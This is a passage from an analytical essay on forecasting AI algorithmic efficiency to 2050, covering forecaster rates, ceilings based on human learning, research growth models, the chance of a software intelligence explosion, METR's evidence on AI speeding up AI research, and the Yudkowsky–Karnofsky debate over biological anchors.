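There is also little reason to expect one rate to hold for so long. The data behind the 8-month halving time cover 11 years, so a projection to 2050 extends the trend for more than twice as long as the record. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they could explain to two changes, so extending the trend means assuming that researchers will keep finding changes of that size and ignoring any change in how much research they do.

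### Rates that forecasters have used

Forecasters in 2022 and 2023 mostly chose lower rates than recent estimates suggest. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts debated and answered forecasting questions about threats to humanity. One question was how much more efficient training on ImageNet would be than it was with AlexNet by the end of 2024 and 2030.

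In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Rose Hadshar converted the answers into yearly rates and compared them with the default rate in Epoch AI's Direct Approach. The table extends each range, and two later ones, to 2050.

| Source | OOM per year | Gain from 2026 to 2050, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.09–0.20 | 2.2–4.8 OOM |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 0.15–0.23 | 3.6–5.5 OOM |
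| Direct Approach default, mid-2023 | 0.21–0.65 | 5.0–15.6 OOM |
| Direct Approach default, October 2023 | 0.24–0.78 | 5.9–18.6 OOM |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 0.30–0.78 | 7.2–18.7 OOM |

The last row comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites a 2024 study for a gain of roughly 2× to 6× per year.

These ranges aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI's are 80% confidence intervals for past progress in computer vision. For the XPT, Hadshar took the group's median 5th-percentile forecasts for 2024 and 2030 and calculated the growth between them, then did the same with the 95th percentiles. The low end is therefore the growth between two pessimistic forecasts, which isn't the same as a pessimistic forecast of growth. The groups were also small, with about 30 superforecasters and 14 to 19 experts answering. Only about two-thirds of the experts specialised in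 AI or in existential risk generally.

The superforecasters' central forecast was close to the top of their range. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar calculates a median halving time of 1.6 years, or 0.19 OOM per year, which gives 4.5 OOM by 2050.

Forecasters worked in teams, and each team summarized its arguments. The higher forecasts mostly extended the trend that Hernandez and Brown had found, a 44× gain in seven years. One team calculated that this would give a total gain of 382× by 2024 and 9,768× by 2030. The growth between those two figures is 0.23 OOM per year, the top of the experts' range. So even the optimistic experts expected progress to continue at its old pace.

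The teams gave several reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Researchers might stop working on the problem. OpenAI had set up a public leaderboard for efficient training, and one team noted that nobody seemed to have submitted anything.
- Developers were concentrating on very large models and on accuracy, with less attention to efficiency.
- There might be a hard limit on how little computation a strong image classifier needs.
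- Past improvements had been uneven, and very fast growth tends not to last.

Other forecasters argued that the technology was still young and that efficiency would matter more as developers ran short of compute. One team pointed to newer image models that seemed to need fewer operations than EfficientNet. Another team mentioned quantum computing, but that would be a hardware gain, so it doesn't belong in an algorithmic forecast.

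Several of the reasons for a slowdown apply much more to ImageNet than to AI as a whole. Researchers can lose interest in reducing the compute needed to train an old image classifier while they work hard on making language models more efficient. The XPT forecasts could therefore be fairly accurate for ImageNet but too low for AI in general.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* also starts from the rate for image models, but multiplies it by a factor for how quickly progress in vision carries over to potentially transformative models. The factor comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff and has a median of about 0.66. This median reduces the central vision estimate from 0.4 to 0.27 OOM per year, which gives 6.4 OOM by 2050 before any ceiling. The staff, like Cotra, expected progress on transformative AI to be slower than progress on a narrow task.

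The choice of rate can greatly change the forecast date. Replacing the Direct Approach's mid-2023 figures for algorithms and spending with the superforecasters' moved its median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2065. Slower growth in spending had the largest effect, closely followed by slower algorithmic progress. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra assumed in her model, but their figures still moved its median from 2050 to about 2090 because they expected much slower progress in hardware prices and spending.

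### How those rates have fared

Later estimates for language models are mostly above the XPT ranges. The 8-month halving time implies progress about twice as fast as the experts' upper figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues found 0.78 for their combined benchmark score, which is above Epoch AI's mid-2023 range and about at the top of the revised one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed 1.0 in 2026, higher than any of the ranges in the table. These estimates include gains from better data, so they don't directly test a forecast about ImageNet.

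The tournament's other AI forecasts were also too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and experts in the field gave 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of those results, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. The same people were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about carbon capture, so they weren't sceptical about technology in general.

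The tournament provides some support for extending trends. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. But many of those questions concerned quantities that change slowly, and the answers came within about three years, so the rule may still fail badly over 24 years.

The superforecasters' range is still useful as a low case because it happens to match the rate that small experiments support for improvements in model design alone.

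### Human learning as evidence about the ceiling

Researchers have few direct measurements of how much algorithms could still improve. Most arguments start from the fact that people learn from far less data than AI models do. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. For a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, the gap is 4.7 to 5.7 orders of magnitude.

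Patel argues that making current models bigger wouldn't close it. The Chinchilla scaling law has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

(E, A and B are constants here, unrelated to effective compute or the efficiency gain.) When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would therefore need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. That is less than one OOM, so people seem to learn in a way that this curve doesn't describe.

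An algorithmic forecast, however, needs the gap in compute, which can be much smaller than the gap in data. Cotra's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP over 18 years. Patel guesses that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 to 100 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if every token used every parameter. The gap in compute is then about 500 to 5,000×, or 2.7 to 3.7 OOM. It is smaller than the gap in data because the brain performs about 100 times as many operations per word as the model does. A mixture-of-experts design would reduce the gap further. An error of one OOM in the estimate for the brain would change the gap by one OOM.

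*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the apparent gap between how much data people and deep learning systems need comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after years of learning how objects move and how other people are likely to behave. The essay cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who removed familiar visual cues from a simple video game, for example by replacing meaningful objects with plain blocks. When they hid the main cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under 2. An AI agent playing a similar game did about as well without most of these cues, because it had never relied on them.

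The essay also estimates that the data children take in by seeing, hearing and feeling could equal or exceed the training data of a frontier model. Patel answers that people blind or deaf from birth miss much of this information and are just as intelligent. This is a strong reason to doubt that the quantity of sensory data explains human learning. But it doesn't weaken the point about prior experience, since blind and deaf people also spend years learning about the world before they take up a new skill.

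Evolution may have provided some of that knowledge too. Patel thinks it can't have provided much, because the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while frontier models take up terabytes. In his view, evolution is more likely to have found good rules for learning than to have stored what people know. If so, evolution's enormous computation resembles the computation used in research. Developers who discovered equally good rules could use them in every later training run without repeating the search.

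The essay's most important claim for the ceiling is that learning from less data may take more compute. For instance, a system can learn a model of its surroundings and then train on simulated experience. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes discusses AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest using its learned model, it would have used 400,000 times less real data, but it would still have had to compute the other games.

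Byrnes nevertheless expects very large reductions in compute. He has guessed that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train human-level AI from scratch, mainly because he thinks the brain does so little computation. He also notes that no known algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay partly agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but expects them to need more compute. Settling the disagreement would require an algorithm that learns as people do.

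### What a human comparison can and cannot show

The human brain is a physical system that reaches human ability with the data and computation available to one person. If the estimate of the brain's computing power is right, and a computer could use equally good learning rules, the ceiling on efficiency gains is at least as high as the efficiency gap between current methods and the brain.

The size of that gap depends on how much compute a human-level model would need today. For a system like the current frontier models, the gap is the roughly 3 OOM calculated above. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor puts the requirement at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. A brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32, so the gap would be about 10.5 OOM. Cotra set a ceiling of only 3 OOM for that anchor, in effect assuming that AI training would never come close to the efficiency of human learning.

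Comparing models with people can't show that researchers will find methods as efficient as human learning by 2050. Patel doubts that developers have made much progress toward such methods in recent years, and thinks most of the improvement in AI has come from more and better data. The comparison also can't set an upper limit on efficiency, because nothing suggests that the brain learns as efficiently as possible. People and models learn different things, too. A frontier model covers far more subjects than any person does, so some of its extra training goes toward that breadth.

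*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models what happens if AI systems take over the work of improving AI software. To estimate how far efficiency could exceed the brain's, Davidson and Houlden asked various people what improvements were possible and how large each gain might be, then had others review the answers. Some improvements were specific enough to estimate roughly. They also added an allowance for improvements nobody had thought of. Davidson calls this allowance "especially ungrounded", but included it to avoid a bias towards low estimates. He accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulation. Their estimate is therefore a reason to consider high ceilings, but it can't rule out low ones.

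The Direct Approach also uses a ceiling based on judgement. Epoch AI polled its staff on how much further algorithms could improve after 2023, and their answers gave a median of about 5.2 OOM and an 80% range of about 2 to 12. At 3× per year, algorithms would have gained 1.4 OOM of that by 2026, leaving 3.8 at the median.

### When the rate stops mattering

Suppose M, counted from 2026, is either 5 or 12 OOM, the middle and top of Epoch AI's range. For each value, the next table shows the gain by 2050 and the year in which progress would reach the ceiling.

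| Rate | Gain by 2050, 5 OOM ceiling | Year reached | Gain by 2050, 12 OOM ceiling | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 36 months | 2.4 OOM | 2076 | 2.4 OOM | after 2100 |
| Halving every 24 months | 3.6 OOM | 2059 | 3.6 OOM | after 2100 |
| Halving every 16 months | 5 OOM | 2048 | 5.4 OOM | 2079 |
| Halving every 8 months | 5 OOM | 2037 | 10.8 OOM | 2053 |
| 3× per year | 5 OOM | 2036 | 11.5 OOM | 2051 |
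| 10× per year | 5 OOM | 2031 | 12 OOM | 2038 |

If the rate s is greater than M/24, efficiency reaches the ceiling M by 2050, and a faster rate doesn't change the 2050 figure. At lower rates, the ceiling has no effect by 2050. The threshold is 0.21 OOM per year for a 5 OOM ceiling (a halving time of about 17 months) and 0.5 OOM per year for a 12 OOM ceiling (about 3.2× per year).

With a 5 OOM ceiling, the disagreement between the XPT and Epoch AI mostly disappears. The superforecasters' range gives 2.2 to 4.8 OOM, and every rate in the Direct Approach's mid-2023 range gives 5. Raising the ceiling to 12 OOM leaves the superforecasters' range unchanged but changes the Direct Approach's to 5 to 12. A forecaster who expects slow progress can largely ignore the ceiling, but one who accepts recent estimates of 3× to 10× per year should spend more effort on the ceiling than on the rate.

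A sudden stop at the ceiling is unrealistic, but smoothing it need not change much. The Direct Approach uses this formula, where x is the uncapped efficiency gain and m is the ceiling, both written as multiples:

capped gain = m × (1 − e^(−x/m))

When the uncapped gain equals the ceiling, the formula gives 63% of the ceiling, a difference of 0.2 OOM from the simple rule. When the uncapped gain is one OOM below the ceiling, the difference is about 0.02 OOM. Cotra's curves slow much earlier because she applied the ceiling to the logarithm of the gain. With a 16-month halving time and a 5 OOM ceiling, the simplified version of her curve gives 4.0 OOM by 2050, one OOM less than the simple rule.

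The rate still determines when the gains arrive. With a 5 OOM ceiling, a 16-month halving time and a 10× yearly gain give the same total gain by 2050, but the faster rate reaches the ceiling 17 years earlier.

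## Letting the rate depend on research inputs

Algorithmic progress comes from research by people and computers, and AI companies have been adding both very quickly. A fixed rate of progress does not account for this growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2–3× per year between 2022 and 2025, and that the total capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3× per year. Experiments use most of a company's research compute. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs.

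The number of human researchers can't keep growing like this until 2050. A field of 1,000 researchers that tripled every year would exceed the world's population within 15 years. If past gains of 3× per year depended on that growth, a forecaster who extends them for 24 years assumes something else will replace the missing researchers.

### A growth model for research

Economists have a standard model of how progress depends on effort, which Cunningham and colleagues take from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

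increase in A per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort, which combines researchers, experiment compute and any work that AI does. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the output at a given moment, and less than 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A grows. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

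growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Both formulas omit a constant that sets the units. More effort raises the growth rate, while past efficiency gains lower it. If λ and β are both 1, a field that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. In this steady state:

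growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ/β

These are continuous growth rates, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or 1.10, and doubling every year is a rate of 0.69. The ratio r is the return to research. Each tenfold increase in research effort eventually adds r OOMs of efficiency, which is one OOM if r is 1 and half an OOM if r is 0.5.

The main evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020). Cunningham and colleagues cite it as finding that traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, need ever more research effort to keep progress steady.

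r can be high even when ideas become much harder to find. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that pace rose 18-fold. If the rise took roughly 45 years, research effort grew by about 6% per year and density by about 35%, so r was above 5.

### If research inputs grow more slowly

Suppose r is 1, and research inputs triple every year until 2030. Then companies run short of money, power or people to hire, and inputs grow by only 20% per year until 2050. In the steady state, A grows at the same rates:

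- 2026 to 2030: 4 years at 3× per year gives 4 × 0.477 = 1.9 OOM.
- 2030 to 2050: 20 years at 1.2× per year gives 20 × 0.079 = 1.6 OOM.

The total is about 3.5 OOM by 2050, without assuming any ceiling on algorithmic efficiency. Holding the rate at 3× per year for all 24 years gives 11.5 OOM, so the assumption about inputs changes the result by a factor of about 100 million.

This calculation makes the slowdown slightly too sharp, because the growth rate of A takes time to fall to its new steady level. Solving the model exactly gives 2.4 OOM after 2030 instead of 1.6 if λ and β are both 1, and 3.0 if both are 0.5. The total is then 4.3 to 4.9 OOM, still less than half the fixed-rate total.

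Progress would continue even if inputs stopped growing. With both exponents at 1 and effort frozen at its 2030 level, A would rise by the same absolute amount every year. It would be 23 times higher in 2050 than in 2030, a further gain of 1.4 OOM.

### When AI does the research

The slowdown is based on the assumption that research depends on people. If AI systems can do the work, better algorithms let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can then find better algorithms. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine what would happen if AI could fully automate AI research while the stock of hardware stayed fixed. They call it a "software intelligence explosion" if progress keeps accelerating under those conditions.

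In the simplest version, research effort rises in proportion to A, so doubling efficiency doubles the effort. Replacing R with A in the growth formula gives:

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as A grows if r is above 1 (meaning λ is larger than β) and falls if r is below 1. The next table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of A after full automation takes six months.

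| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Gain after 20 years with fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 256 years | 1.6 OOM |
| 0.8 | 7 months | 2.4 years | 3.7 OOM |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 12 OOM |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | reaches any ceiling within 4 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | reaches any ceiling within 2 years |

For r above 1, the formula gives infinite efficiency after a finite time. That is impossible, so in practice forecasting efficiency in 2050 means estimating its upper limit.

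An r below 1 can still produce a large gain by 2050. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after full automation, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, so the first doubling might be much faster. If that doubling took one month, 20 years of slowing progress would add 2.4 OOM at an r of 0.5 and 6.7 OOM at an r of 0.8.

The threshold of 1 applies only if research effort rises as fast as efficiency, and a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent that. In one model by Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour multiplies effort by only about 3.5. If labour is the only input that grows with A, r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate.

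Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as many operations, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, which brings the threshold back towards 1. This works if small experiments are informative, but doesn't help much if researchers have to test each idea at close to the full size of a frontier training run. Eth and Davidson also suggest that efficiency gains could progressively shorten the months-long training of each new generation of AI.

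### Estimates of r

Dividing the past growth rate of A by the past growth rate of research inputs gives an estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues use a gain of 3× per year for A, the rate implied by the 8-month halving time. They assume that inputs also tripled each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the threshold in the simplest model.

Small changes in either number move r well away from 1. The next table uses rates of progress that they list from other studies, and two growth rates for inputs.

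| Yearly gain in A | r if inputs double yearly | r if inputs triple yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining at small scale) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5× (pretraining at frontier scale) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3× (pretraining, 8-month halving) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10× (all training) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Eth and Davidson concluded that r is probably above 1, because AI software has likely improved faster than research effort has grown. They measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field. This measure leaves out experiment compute, so if compute grew faster than the number of researchers, their estimate of r is too high.

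Cunningham and colleagues do include compute in principle. They define the growth of effort as an average of the growth in researchers, experiment compute and compute for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. But companies don't publish those shares, and total headcount includes many people who aren't researchers. The compute used to run AI researchers may also be changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

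The ratio of the two growth rates equals r only when A grows at a steady rate, and growth would no longer be steady if AI sped up its own development. The past data also come almost entirely from human research, so using them assumes that AI systems doing research will face the same diminishing returns as people.

### Whether current AI is past the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which multiplying effective compute by e, or about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points. Progress accelerates with other inputs fixed if this product is greater than 1:

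r × (proportional rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5

If r is 1, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make programmers more productive. In a later Anthropic survey, staff reported that AI made them about 4× as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

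On these figures, AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but this conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve 10× per year while inputs triple, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. However, that estimate is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and labour is only one part of research effort. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, a fourfold gain in labour works out at about 5% per point, which is below both thresholds.

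An average since early 2025 could also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### How forecasting models include the feedback

Tom Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE, a model of AI automation and the economy, keep the basic method of the biological anchors report but let AI speed up research along the way.

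*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how both do this. They divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must grow to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. At each point, research effort depends on the share of tasks automated, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments. A growth model like the one above converts this effort into better software, which raises effective compute and allows more automation. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for human-level AI, and with more recent data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

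The AI Futures model uses a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, instead of a comparison with the brain. It also treats coding and "research taste" as separate skills. Automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, while better taste means choosing more useful experiments and learning more from each one. The distinction matters when compute for experiments is scarce. Once a company has more AI programmers than its chips can keep busy, extra programmers add little, but better taste still gets more progress from the same chips.

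In the model's fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate. Whether this happens depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its authors, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to far surpassing the best people at nearly all mental work within a year, and a 43% chance that it does so within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% after considering factors outside the model, such as AI also helping to design and make chips.

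*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives the conditions for acceleration and shows how bottlenecks could end it, but doesn't predict a date. For example, suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100× more efficient reduces total compute from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until someone improved the other process.

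Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help most where results are easy to check. It is easy to verify that a model runs faster, but testing a new network design may require a large training run. They also say AI could get very good at improving its own training and at other easily checked tasks, but progress slowly at messier work. In that case, a forecast of A for mathematics or programming could be far too high for other abilities.

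They also consider the money that better AI brings in, which can pay for more chips and data. Calculations with fixed hardware leave this out. This revenue probably matters more for a forecast to 2050 than for one that covers the first year after full automation, because companies have time to build many more chips by 2050.

### Scale-dependent improvements and r

Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain grew with the size of training runs, which is a reason to lower estimates of r. If larger training runs increased the measured growth of A, the same research would have produced less progress on fixed hardware.

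Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the correction is small. In his example, a company trains a larger model each year. Its 2026 methods seem about 3× as efficient as its 2025 methods, but the 2026 model also had three times the training compute. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

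Reducing the gain from 3× to 2.5× per year lowers r by about 17%. The effect is small because the company compares each year's methods with those of the year before, so the comparison includes only one year's growth in compute. Comparing new methods with much older ones would include all the growth in between. Davidson made up the numbers to show how a company could make the correction, so the real correction could be larger or smaller. Even a 17% reduction would matter if r is close to 1, since it would lower an estimate of 1.1 to about 0.9.

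His reply also depends on how the gain is measured. He guesses that AI companies compare one year with the next, and he may well be right about their internal figures. But the 3× per year that Cunningham and colleagues use comes from models released over 11 years. In a similarly long comparison by Forethought, holding compute fixed cut the growth rate of A, and therefore r, by almost half.

Researchers may also be unable to find such improvements without larger training runs. Josephson and his team concluded that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Measuring last year's gains at constant compute doesn't rule this out, because the company found those methods while its compute was growing.

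Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches the level of training compute. After that, even a huge improvement in algorithms doesn't raise capability until the company can train larger models. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept scaling them up. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for methods that work well at a fixed size, as university researchers with small budgets already do.

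### How much AI already contributes

In July 2026 METR tested how well AI agents could speed up NanoGPT training without human help. It estimated that each 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour, then measured how much the agents achieved as they spent more on running costs and experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that agents quickly use up the ideas they can find, and that running more copies would add little. The test didn't measure how much agents help human researchers, or what more capable agents would find.

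Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at deciding what to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite *When AI builds itself* (2026), in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared decisions about AI research made by Claude Code, the company's coding tool, with those made by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and in April 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, beat them 64% of the time.

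This fits the AI Futures model's emphasis on taste as a way to get more out of scarce experiment compute. But a 64% win rate doesn't show how much extra progress the better decisions would produce, or how far taste can improve.

The most direct evidence from inside a company comes from an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4× when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment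 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Doubling the overall pace would require a much larger increase in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that effective compute grows through both algorithms and training compute. If each normally contributes half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double total growth on their own. Cotra uses a range of 2–3×. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4–9×. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises her rough estimate to 10×. Anthropic staff informally report about 12×, but both numbers are very uncertain.

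In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the speedup AI caused. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. Tadepalli calculates that this extra compute would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%. The correction is only as reliable as his estimate of the extra compute, which he infers from Anthropic's incentives.

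His argument also affects what we can infer about bottlenecks from the speedup. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the pace of Anthropic's progress doubled although training compute did not grow any faster. He takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. This evidence is weaker if compute for experiments did grow faster. Davidson still finds it plausible that a bottleneck will appear later, perhaps when progress is several times faster than today. He thinks the METR report makes an intelligence explosion more likely but that "it could still go either way".

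A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1, because a large increase in research labour would speed up progress for a while at any value of r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, argues that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. Companies could do this more cheaply by varying the amount of AI labour instead of moving people between teams. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

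## Adding breakthroughs to a steady trend

Discoveries arrive one at a time, and a few matter far more than the rest, but in a growth model, research effort produces smooth progress. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that this mismatch makes forecasts like the biological anchors report close to worthless.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

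Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much compute they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but have no good way to measure the other two.

Yudkowsky's main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky treats this as a failed forecast of AI in 2010, though Moravec may have had a later date in mind, since he didn't expect a $1,000 computer to match that speed until 2030. In 1988 programmers mostly wrote a program and ran it. Moravec couldn't have known that the field would switch to methods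 that use far more compute for training than for running.

Cotra allowed for better methods by assuming that the compute needed would halve every 2 to 3.5 years. Yudkowsky thought no halving time could represent a real change of method. He expected researchers to find "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way". He also applied her rate to the past, where it seemed to imply that someone could have matched GPT-2 using only pre-Transformer methods and about twice the compute, or played professional-level Go using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

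The GPT-2 example does count against her rate. If we extend Gundlach and colleagues' curves to GPT-2's training compute, an LSTM would have needed more than 100 times as much compute, not twice as much. But a forecaster can account for that by choosing a faster rate. The Go example is harder to account for, because the methods of 2006 might not have reached that level with any realistic amount of compute.

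Yudkowsky also thought AI would come before 2050. He argued that researchers look for the cheapest and quickest route, so if deep learning would take 30 years, somebody would probably find a better method first. In the essay's dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that if nobody knows what method will work, a missing idea could delay AI as easily as a new one could hasten it. He partly concedes this and separates his claim that the biological estimates are very weak evidence about the date from his own view that AI will come earlier.

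Yudkowsky expected an error in that direction because knowledge accumulates. In 1960, the only known route to human-level AI might have been to rerun evolution, at about 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, cut that by roughly ten orders of magnitude, and he expected later methods to bring the requirement closer to what a single brain uses. This is a good reason to expect the requirement to fall, but it doesn't help predict when, and he doubted that anyone could time such changes more than about two years ahead.

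Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this criticism targeted assumptions the report doesn't make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by brute-force training. On his reading, Cotra calculated when brute force would become affordable. By then, somebody may have used that route or a cheaper one, so the calculation gives a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive.

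He put the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He could sympathise with estimates of 25% or 75% for 2060, but not with estimates above 50% for 2036. He accepted that a breakthrough, perhaps one inspired by neuroscience, could bring AI much sooner, but saw no particular reason to expect a completely different paradigm within 15 years.

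An upper limit of this kind only works if brute force would eventually succeed, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably work, given decades to refine it.

### How the two positions have fared

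Neither side has clearly won. In his 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says the new paradigm he took Yudkowsky to be predicting has not appeared. But he credits Yudkowsky's argument that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would replace it. So far, deep learning seems to be succeeding quickly.

Whether there has been a paradigm shift depends on what counts as one. Alexander thinks reasoning models were too small a change. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), lists "shifting the paradigm" separately from ordinary efficiency gains and gives the reinforcement learning behind these models as his example. Developers had spent so little on this kind of training that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

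Yudkowsky also wrote that even a small change within deep learning would overturn Cotra's calculation if it made compute requirements fall by more than half every two years. Measured efficiency gains of around 3× per year are well above that rate. His example was mixture of experts, which he didn't expect to succeed but which is now common in large models.

His guess about GPT-4 has held up less well, since models have gone far beyond it. But the guess hasn't been tested cleanly, because developers also changed the data, post-training and design.

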